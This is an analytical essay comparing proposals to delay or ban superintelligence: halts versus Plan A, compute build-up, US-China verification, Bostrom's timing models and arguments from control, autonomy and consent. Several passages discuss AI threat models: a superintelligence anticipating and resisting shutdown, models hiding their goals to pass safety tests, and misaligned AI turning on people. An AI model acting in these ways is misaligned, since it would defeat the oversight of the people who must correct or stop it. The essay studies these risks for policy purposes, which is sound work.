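Under Plan S, governments would stop making AI more capable before it reached the level of top experts. Plan A's authors prefer temporary versions of Plan S, which would also schedule the arrival of superintelligence. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes one of their supplements, which describes a first step of several years in which AI stays at the same level while the world works out a safe way forward, and a second in which development resumes. Lifland favours a halt of at least three to five years, followed by much slower progress than under Plan A, first to top-expert-level AI and then to superintelligence.

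Lifland thinks Plan S would be much better than Plans B, C and D but worse than Plan A, mainly because the deal might fail. He puts the chance of failure within five years at roughly 35 to 40 per cent, with wide uncertainty. About half of that is the chance that the deal dissolves, and the other half is the chance that it remains formally in force but no longer has much effect.

If the deal dissolved after three years, better AIs under Plan A would have spent much of that time on alignment research and on helping governments make decisions, and researchers would have studied systems closer to the dangerous kind. Under Plan S, people would have had the same three years but far less help from AI. Lifland argues that if the deal will last only a limited time, it is better to use that time to make AI more capable, as long as people can do so with high confidence that it is safe.

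The estimate matters a great deal to this argument, and there is little to base it on. Of Alexander's examples, the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Friedman cites another of the group's figures, a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk stayed constant, Lifland's range would imply 58 to 64 per cent over ten years. Both figures can be right only if a deal that survives its first five years has a 13 to 20 per cent chance of failing in the next five. That would fit Lifland's guess that better AI would give governments technologies for keeping the deal stable, but he isn't confident of this, and AI progress could also upset the deal.

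If the risk of failure were very low, Lifland would rate the two plans about equally and might prefer Plan S. Even then, he thinks governments should aim to build superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics and nuclear war would remain a danger in the meantime and somebody might build it in secret. The first reason assumes that superintelligence would remove more danger than it added, which a supporter of permanent prevention would not accept.

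People who prefer a halt reply that a halt would be much easier to govern. Officials can apply the rule "Don't train new AI until there is very strong agreement that it's a good idea". Plan A instead requires regulators to judge, year after year, which new systems are safe enough, while companies stay in the habit of training stronger ones. Some of these critics add that the deal lacks good procedures for making these judgements.

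A halt is also a clear rule, because anyone who trains a more capable model has broken it. If companies may instead develop AI only up to the level of top experts, people will argue about where that level is, and each small step past it will look harmless. Letting companies get that close to the limit could itself weaken the agreement.

The containment measures would also have to work for years at dozens of companies. If each of 24 companies had a 1 per cent chance each year of a serious lapse, and the lapses were independent, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 70 per cent. These numbers are invented, and other safeguards might stop a lapse from becoming a catastrophe. But letting many companies reach the frontier makes a serious lapse at one of them more likely.

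In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, Nate Soares praises Plan A as the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects that people who work with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is likely to be that nobody should push on to superintelligence with anything like current methods. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

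Lifland accepts that the first phase of Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong. But if governments mean to resume development afterwards, they will have to make the same difficult judgements then. A halt would give them more time to prepare, but only a halt intended to be permanent would avoid those judgements. Simplicity is therefore a better argument for a permanent ban than for Plan S as Lifland describes it.

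Governments could also limit the damage if the deal collapsed by closing chip factories as well as laboratories, so that a race could not restart at full speed the next day. This might work, but it would make hidden chips more important. A secret store of 100,000 chips would matter little next to Plan A's enormous monitored data centres, but it might be decisive in a world that had stopped making such chips.

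### The compute that piles up

Plan A relies on larger training runs, so the world would build many more chips during the delay. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder stacked inside a city to help its people study an approaching fire. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the group's own projections to find that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, an intelligence explosion would go much faster than it would have without the delay.

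The size of the speedup depends on how far AI research is limited by compute. Davidson uses the group's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate, about three times. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year at 2030 levels of compute.

| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of explosion, at five times faster per tenfold | Length of explosion, at three times faster per tenfold |
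|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks | About six weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | About four and a half days |

By 2040, even the lower figure would leave governments almost no time to respond. Besides using chips, a cheat could adopt all at once the methods that companies had published and regulators had then judged too dangerous to use. More companies and countries would also have the means to cheat.

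How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If a race would almost certainly have killed everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But Davidson also considers a world in which a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent. In that world, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avert.

The proposed delay would rely on "mutually assured compute destruction." The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize or destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also have switches that let the rival government disable them. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's new data centres and expect to lose its own.

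Davidson doubts that governments could detect cheating and destroy the chips within a few days, but he worries most that they would choose not to destroy them. The fear of retaliation that stops governments from firing nuclear weapons would also stop them from destroying a cheat's data centres. To prevent quick rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could replace them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

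China would have a further reason to hesitate. In Plan A's projections for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Only the reserves that each country keeps in storage would survive the destruction. These are divided in the proportions that held before the deal, with 80 per cent belonging to the United States and 8 per cent to China. If China punished American cheating in the agreed way, it would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

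Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the arrangement is a fail-safe and Plan A could go ahead without it, at greater risk. If the deal collapsed, he said, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and he would rather give them a way to do it that is less likely to start a world war. That is a fair reason to make the chips easy to destroy, but it doesn't show that anyone would destroy them. Friedman adds that valuable, vulnerable sites could tempt a government to strike first or act on a false alarm.

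Larsen has conceded much of this. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, he thinks building more data centres during the delay is a good idea only if moving quickly has big advantages and both verification and the destruction of compute are reliable. If Davidson is right about governments' reluctance, the destruction of compute is not reliable.

Davidson suggests doing the reverse of Plan A at first, by freezing the number of chips and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. The drawbacks are that secret projects could obtain new methods more easily than chips, and that smaller models might have to reason in a form people cannot read, which would make them harder to check. But governments that began this way could build more data centres later if they needed them, while governments that began with Plan A would struggle to tear down trillions of dollars' worth. Davidson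 is arguing about which kind of schedule to choose, and still agrees that AI progress will have to slow at some point and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

### State power and central planning

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the UK government, objects to any plan this large. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group's reply, quotes his nine objections at length. In his view, a small elite would decide which research to allow, cap the world's compute and robots, and hand out the profits from the resulting scarcity. He thinks societies do better by trial and error, with strict precautions only for a few dangers such as engineered diseases.

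Krier also thinks Plan A focuses on the danger from powerful companies and neglects the danger from powerful states, which have committed most of history's worst abuses. The plan would let governments monitor data centres and shut down most of the compute used for training. The monitoring is meant to catch countries that break the deal, and he sees little in it to stop a government from using its new powers against its own citizens.

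The reply accuses Krier of misrepresenting Plan A, and on one point it is clearly right. Plan A has no world regulator. Each government regulates its own companies, several companies compete, and officials ban only the most dangerous kinds of research. The reply also says that the delay would provide ten more years of trial and error, compared with a few months in a race. Krier says that people would understand AI much less well today if development had stopped at GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The reply accepts this, which is why Plan A would let AI reach the level of top experts before holding it there. Krier's example therefore counts more against an early halt than against Plan A.

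In response to concerns about state power, proponents of the delay argue that the US government can already take control of an AI company through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, or cut off its revenue with export controls. Publishing the research would let courts, journalists and foreign governments see what only companies and officials can see now. They could then notice if a regulator punished one company and spared another for the same conduct.

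This is a good answer for a country with independent courts and a free press but, as Krier says, a much weaker one for China. It also deals with secrecy better than with force, because a citizen who can read how a model was trained still cannot stop a government from using it for surveillance. In the discussion below the reply, one author accepted that Plan A would increase governments' involvement in AI, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to handle it badly. He prefers tradable permits for compute, which leave more decisions to the market, though a government would still set the number of permits.

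Several readers thought the reply treated honest disagreements as misrepresentations. Krier disagrees with the authors most about how fast AI will change the world. He doubts that the economy will grow by 50 per cent in 2032, or that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden leap. If he is right, governments would take on exceptional powers to prevent an emergency that would not have happened anyway. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, agrees that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

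### Would Washington and Beijing both sign?

Plan A predicts that China would accept a delay because it is losing the race. Under the plan, China would see American research, its companies would have time to catch up, and it would no longer risk facing a rival with a monopoly on superintelligence. Friedman replies that these terms are the most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that kept the American lead would fail because Beijing would see it as containment.

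By Plan A's own projections, the United States would go from having ten times as much compute as China before the deal to less than twice as much in 2040. Davidson is also concerned that if the deal broke down and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would be in a much stronger position to win than it is today.

Some American analysts reject arms control for AI altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. Officials who share this premise will see Plan A's wide diffusion as surrendering an advantage.

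Whether any deal could satisfy both sides depends partly on how dangerous they think a race is. Suppose Washington values winning the race at 100, sharing the frontier with China at 60 and catastrophe at 0. If Plan A carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, as Kokotajlo estimates, the deal is worth 51. If the United States were certain to win a race that didn't end in catastrophe, racing would be worth more than the deal unless the risk of catastrophe exceeded 49 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people, so with those values he would sign, while an official who put the risk from a race at 10 per cent would not.

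The authors expect frightening events to change officials' minds. Friedman objects that this treats disagreement as ignorance. Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under the Communist Party's control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. In the example, they would value sharing the frontier at well below 60, and a more alarming estimate of the risk might not persuade them to sign.

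Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out its side. The US president would need to direct private companies as firmly as Beijing can, despite Congress, the courts and the states. China would need to become as open to auditors as American institutions are. Other countries would also have to cooperate, and the plan offers them data centres and a share of the wealth. But Canadian voters might not welcome Chinese data centres placed in Canada because American forces could easily capture them there.

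He would begin with a much more limited agreement, in which the two countries could notify each other of large projects, allow limited inspections of civilian data centres, test AI systems for particular catastrophic abilities and set up crisis hotlines. Each could withdraw after a notice period, and a deal like Plan A would be a distant possibility. The two countries are more likely to agree to this, but it might not delay superintelligence at all if AI research becomes fully automated by 2028 or 2030.

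Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret writing a story in which almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow them too. A delay could then begin before China had agreed to anything, but the United States would have to limit its own companies without a Chinese promise in return.

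## Does weighing lives against risk favour a date, a long delay or never?

Even if every government honoured a delay, people would keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom weighs those deaths against the risk of catastrophe in his 2026 paper on timing. About 170,000 people die every day. Some people warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and he replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it.

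Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient that day, but without it the patient has only months to live. It can make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for very long. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Kokotajlo and others use, because someone who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed.

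### Launch now or never

Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, and the generations who would never be born do not add to the loss.

His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of that, launching is better for life expectancy when

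(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 per cent.

Even at a 90 per cent risk of extinction, people could expect 140 years on average instead of 40.

The break-even risk depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. Bostrom calculates that it would be 33 per cent if the gain were only 20 years. He also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred did, and the rest still had 40 years to live, the break-even risk would be about 25 per cent, and the other 99 would be risking their lives without gaining any years.

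The break-even risk also depends on how impatient people are. If they value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the middle rate in Bostrom's models, then by his formulas 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18. The break-even risk then falls from 97 to 44 per cent. It would rise to 72 per cent if life after superintelligence were also twice as good.

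Some readers objected that a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude, which may be worse than death and would make a given chance of failure harder to accept. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might also leave some people alive, which would make the same chance of failure easier to accept.

### How long to wait

Governments could also wait to launch superintelligence until researchers have made it safer. In Bostrom's next model the risk falls by a fixed share each year while people go on dying of other causes. The table gives the wait that maximises life expectancy, without discounting later years.

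| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, apparently a misprint, since his formula gives 31.4.)

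Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. Waiting achieves nothing if researchers make no progress on reducing the risk, and a short wait is enough if they make very fast progress.

A simplified rule, offered as an illustration and not taken from the paper, shows what drives these results. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, so a launch today has an 80 per cent chance of success. If 0.75 per cent of people die each year, a year's wait leaves 99.25 per cent of them to benefit. To make up for the deaths, the chance of success must rise to 0.8 ÷ 0.9925, or 80.6 per cent, so the risk must fall by about 0.6 percentage points that year. In general, waiting another year pays while

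yearly fall in risk ÷ chance of survival > yearly death rate.

The rule ignores the value of the extra year itself, which is tiny compared with 1,400 years.

About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, which is 170,000 people a day or 62 million a year. Bostrom uses a much higher rate. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies every year from the start. At that rate, the risk would have to fall by about 2 percentage points a year to justify waiting.

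Most people die old, so relatively few of those alive today would die in the first years of a delay. Bostrom's model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay more than threefold. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of eight months and a launch at 19 per cent risk. With an annual death rate of 0.75 per cent, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years and a launch at 6 per cent risk. The wait should be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but still much longer than eight months.

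Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the best wait is 29 years if a 50 per cent risk falls by 1 per cent a year, and 142 years if it falls by only 0.1 per cent a year. The model includes only people alive now, and none of them would live to see a launch in 142 years, so for them that delay is the same as never launching.

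### Move quickly, then pause

In the models so far, people can launch superintelligence at any time, although nobody can build it yet. Bostrom adds a first stage in which researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second stage they have a system that is ready to launch, so they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work. He assumes that from that point risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for another year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

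If safety improves fastest in the last stage before launch, it makes sense to reach that stage sooner and spend time in it. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the first stage would take five years, with risk falling by 5 per cent a year. The best pause before launch is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 per cent. If decision-makers could skip the first stage, the best choice in both cases would be to skip it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

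The best pause lengths in Bostrom's results largely follow from his assumptions about safety progress. Many of them are 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, exactly the points at which he assumes this progress slows. There is little evidence about when it would slow, and a later slowdown could justify a longer pause.

Plan A also proposes using capable AIs to help with alignment before anyone builds superintelligence, but it would slow the approach as well and then hold AI at the level of top experts for about five years. It differs from Bostrom partly on when the danger begins. In his model, the danger begins at launch, and somebody decides when to launch. If an intelligence explosion began while companies were hurrying through the first stage, there might be no chance to pause. Bostrom does try doubling the death rate in the second stage, in case nearly finished AI makes the world more dangerous, and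 this shortens the best pause. But a higher death rate does not represent losing the ability to choose when to launch.

In another version, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from whether it passes or fails tests. The best plan is a rule for responding to the results. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years at a slightly higher risk. This is a good argument for a lifting condition over a date, provided the tests are informative and those in charge act on the results. AIs that could hide their goals would undermine this argument.

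Bostrom does not conclude that governments should impose a pause. A pause could drive development underground or into the military, or let compute build up and enable a sudden leap, which Davidson also fears. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause would become permanent. When the launch date arrives, people may think "not today" and keep postponing it. The officials in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting will suit them. He thinks the danger is greatest under a tightly enforced international ban, because development could not continue anywhere else. He finds it more attractive for the leading company to pause and use its lead for safety work, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he says any such lead is currently a few months, which may be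 too short even for the pauses in his own model.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old will almost certainly survive a ten-year delay, while an 85-year-old probably won't. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from an early success. He thinks this also holds for people in poorer countries, who have fewer years left on average despite being younger. A prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, therefore favours an earlier launch.

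The conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. The 85-year-old has fewer years ahead, but if a launch killed both people tomorrow, the 20-year-old would have lived far fewer years. Bostrom considers the view that a life is full after about 70 years and further years add little. He accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer. Very long lives would be worth less, and a failed launch could deprive the young of a full life, while the old, having already had one, would have little to lose.

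He rejects the view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not settle whether their claim to more years is as strong as a young person's claim to reach 70.

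### If future generations count

By contrast, Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* takes an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later. In a footnote, he now summarises the paper as finding that even very long delays can in theory be best on that view if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Suppose civilisation could last a billion years and every year were equally valuable. A ten-million-year delay would lose 1 per cent of that future, so it would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A 50-year delay would be worth it if it cut the risk by one in 20 million. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls that Bostrom reached a similar result in 2013, when he calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point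 would be worth at least 100 million lives.

On this scale, the deaths during a delay hardly affect the result. The main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy civilisation first. The timing rule still works if the yearly risk of that happening replaces the death rate. The table compares three cases in which the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The first two waits come from Bostrom's formula, and the 0.1 per cent in the third case is invented.

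| Yearly cost of waiting | Fall in AI risk needed at first | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die | 2 percentage points | 8 months | 19% |
| 0.75% of people die | 0.6 points | About 11 years | 6% |
| 0.1% chance that something else ends civilisation | 0.08 points | About 29 years | 0.9% |

The impersonal view does not always favour decades of delay. If the chance of some other existential catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, the wait in the last row would drop to about eight years. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, which is concerning if they are the ones deciding.

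On the impersonal view, a long delay loses little, but a permanent one could be disastrous. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if nobody dies early. Suppose people renounced advanced technology, lived comfortably on Earth for another million years and then died out in a natural disaster they could not prevent. They would have had 0.1 per cent of the billion-year future in the earlier example. By this measure, their choice would be almost as bad as extinction tomorrow.

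This argument assumes that it is a loss if possible future people never exist, which many philosophers deny. It also counts against a ban on superintelligence only if people could not achieve most of that future without superintelligence, and they might settle other planets slowly with human science and weaker AI. A ban is a catastrophe in this sense only if nobody ever lifts it, and a government can lift one after 200 years, whereas extinction is permanent. Someone who takes the impersonal view therefore has good reason to support a long ban with a condition for ending it, and to care a great deal about whether that condition can be met in practice.

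### Killing 97 per cent to save 3

In footnote 21 of the 2026 paper, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also represent the expected share of the population that dies. A reader of the online version objected that the simplest model would then count it as an improvement to kill 97 per cent of people now so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. People's average remaining life would be 42 years instead of the 40 years they would otherwise have, but almost everyone would call this an atrocity.

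The reader argued that the gamble on superintelligence is even worse than the killing, because the killing would leave about 250 million people, who could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble has a 97 per cent chance of leaving nobody.

Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable". Later parts of his analysis consider fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the results were the same. The killing would also have very unequal results, which some people think is bad in itself.

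The first reply is fair, but the objection also applies to the later models, though the numbers are lower. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent. By the logic of footnote 21, launching then is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The reply about inequality is weak because a failed gamble produces equal results only by killing everyone.

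Bostrom is right that killing people differs from letting technology advance. But the calculation doesn't account for this difference, and people who launch a superintelligence are also doing something to everyone else, most of whom never agreed to it. The objection shows that expected years of life cannot be the only thing that matters, though it doesn't show that the risk is never worth taking.

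### What people want

Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that few would accept even 1 per cent. He offers no survey evidence, but Bostrom himself says few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

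Bostrom tries to allow for this by counting each extra year as worth less than the last, at a rate taken from health research. In the simplest model, that adjustment lowers the break-even risk only from 97 to about 93 per cent. The research concerns ordinary lifespans, so it may be a poor guide to how people value 1,400 years. Someone who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 should refuse any risk above 50 per cent.

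Häggström also thinks the focus on people now alive works as a "deniability clause", letting Bostrom disown the conclusion as merely what one moral view implies while policymakers remember the advice to hurry. Replying to similar complaints online, Bostrom said he would not endorse that view all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a faction in a parliament.

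That is a normal way to do philosophy, and the paper's subtitle limits it to existing people. Still, Häggström has a point about how readers will use the paper. The surgery analogy holds only if future generations do not count, because a patient who dies in surgery can leave children behind, whereas a failed launch would kill the children too. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in his conclusion without repeating that condition.

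Bostrom considers people's concern for others but thinks it roughly cancels out. Grandparents might accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people also want their parents and grandparents to live. This may be right about love between people who are alive now, but it does not cover the wish that humanity should continue, which many people have even if they will never meet their descendants. Bostrom leaves that to an analysis of existential risk that he says he may never write.

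Even a modest concern for future people could change the answer. The reader who raised the footnote 21 objection also reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19 to 6 per cent.

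### Superintelligence or nothing

In the simplest model, people who give up superintelligence also give up any increase in lifespan. Several readers thought this was a false choice, because human researchers and less capable AI could also make progress against ageing.

Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years. He also tests a case in which the death rate drops to its post-superintelligence level as soon as a system is ready to launch. If the system is ready today and carries an 80 per cent risk, the best pause grows from about 6 years to 18, or to 34 if people discount the future at 1.5 per cent instead of 3.

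Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion more than many of the factors he models in detail. When a reader complained about this, he replied that progress on ageing has been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause late.

The number of people who would die waiting for better medicine also depends on the kind of delay. Under Plan A, AIs as good as the best human scientists could work on medicine for years before anybody built superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty would stop AI from reaching that level, so more people would probably die during a delay of the same length. New treatments would still need clinical trials and time to reach billions of people, as Bostrom says, so neither plan would cut the death rate quickly.

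### Soon, much later or never

None of these calculations supports a fixed date. Each gives a level of risk at which to launch, and converting that level into a year requires an assumption about how fast the risk will fall. A treaty that allowed superintelligence in 2040 regardless of the state of safety research would depend on that assumption being right.

An early launch of superintelligence is best if only people now alive count, if success would give most of them centuries of good life, and if the risk is either low or unlikely to fall much with further work. The case for it is stronger for people who expect to die soon, and weaker at realistic death rates than at the rates Bostrom uses.

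A delay of decades is best if future generations count, the risk from superintelligence keeps falling, and other existential dangers are small. It can also be best for people alive today if medicine greatly extends their lives without superintelligence.

On the person-affecting stance, never building superintelligence is best if the risk always stays above the break-even level, which is 97 per cent in the simplest model and 44 per cent with 3 per cent discounting. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk with current methods is close to 100 per cent, so they could accept Bostrom's ethics and still want a ban until the methods change. On the impersonal view, never building it is best only if the risk will stay very high for ever or humanity could have nearly as good a future without it. People who think nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives can also conclude, without using these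 numbers, that it should never be built.

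## What is the case for not building it at all?

Bostrom assumes in his calculations that research can reduce the danger of superintelligence. Anyone who wants a permanent ban needs reasons that would still hold if that research succeeded. Opponents of building superintelligence mostly rely on five arguments, several of which support only a ban that could later be lifted.

### Control

One argument is that nobody could ever show superintelligence to be safe:

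1. Nobody should build superintelligence without first showing that people could control it.
2. Nobody will ever be able to show this.
3. So nobody should build it, in 2040 or on any other date.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defends it in *Control Inversion*. In his view, people control an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks such control is essentially impossible with a superintelligence, because it would be faster and better at strategy than the people trying to restrain it.

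*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a chief executive whose staff all work 100 times as fast as their boss. In one working day, the staff would do about five months' work. The chief executive could approve the results but could hardly follow how the staff reached them. Aguirre also cites control-systems researcher Ross Ashby's principle that a controller needs roughly as many possible responses as the system it controls has ways of behaving.

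This principle limits people's ability to steer a system precisely more than their ability to stop it. An off switch with only two positions can stop a machine with a million parts. But a superintelligence might foresee that people would try to switch it off, and nobody could safely test whether it would let them.

Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that limits in logic and computing make complete control unattainable. By complete control, Haider means that people can fully predict what the AI will do and that it always meets its safety requirements. People can have some control without full prediction, since the owner of a strong chess program can turn it off even though nobody can predict its every move. Many of the known limits in computing also concern methods meant to check every possible program, so engineers might still prove a particular program safe if they designed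 it with the proof in mind.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that nobody has formally established that people could control superintelligence. That is hard to dispute, but it is only a reason to wait, since somebody may establish it later. Aguirre also allows for that possibility and would wait until people can build superintelligence safely, preferably with a proof.

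People might not need to control a superintelligence if it were moral. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* sets out the view that great intelligence should include moral insight. One piece of evidence for this view is that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. This evidence is weak, mainly because the scientists were all humans with human upbringings, and partly because the Nazis persecuted many of them.

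*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* offers a different reply based on evolutionary biology and game theory. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) The paper argues that even AI with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with people or avoid them, and would be unlikely to wipe them out. But the argument relies on how agents behave when each has power over the other, and people might not have much power over a superintelligence for long.

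### Power and purpose

Suppose researchers solve alignment, and a superintelligence does exactly what its owners want. Some people would still object:

1. People with an obedient adviser that is better than they are at everything will end up letting it make every important decision.
2. People who have done this no longer govern themselves.
3. No benefit could make up for that loss.
4. So nobody should build even an obedient superintelligence.

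Aguirre explains how the first step could happen without a rebellion. The machine's advice would be good so often that the person in charge would eventually do little except approve it. Competition would speed this up, because a company or an army that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't.

He adds that no machine can be both completely obedient and completely benevolent, because people sometimes give harmful orders. A machine that refused those orders might run the world well, but people would not be in control. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it would follow them.

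It also matters whose orders a superintelligence would obey. If the United States had an obedient one, China would see it as a threat to its own existence and try to steal or destroy it, and the United States would do the same if China had one. Aguirre thinks such a struggle would end in a ruined world, in several hostile powers each with its own superintelligence, or in one group ruling everyone else.

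For some people, the loss of human autonomy is reason enough not to build superintelligence. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* says that creating superintelligent agents, even aligned ones, would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* asks whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", where machines with better morals quietly limit what people can do. The same essay replies that people have also given up the freedom to keep slaves or send children to work in factories, and that this was progress. That is true, but people made those changes themselves, through argument and law.

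A better reply is that people could order an obedient machine to leave certain decisions to them. Voters let central bankers set interest rates without giving up self-government, since they can take the power back. Keeping decisions with people would require competitors to all refrain from handing them to machines, which is difficult but not obviously impossible. How much self-government people would lose also depends on how much they have now, and someone living under a cruel dictator has little.

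As for purpose, people still play chess, although computers have been better at it for decades. This shows that people can enjoy an activity without being the best at it. But that is less comforting to a nurse or an engineer who values being needed.

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of Catholic teaching. The Vatican's notice announcing it, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". The pope signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of workers. The subject and the date suggest a concern with human dignity and work, which a machine that follows instructions could threaten as much as one that doesn't. But the notice does not mention superintelligence, and someone who wants to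 safeguard people could support a permanent ban, a conditional one or strict rules for the AI that companies already sell.

### Consent

A third argument does not depend on exactly how dangerous superintelligence is, as long as the danger is serious:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
2. Anyone who built superintelligence would expose everyone on Earth to such a risk.
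3. Everyone on Earth will never consent.
4. So it would always be wrong to build it.

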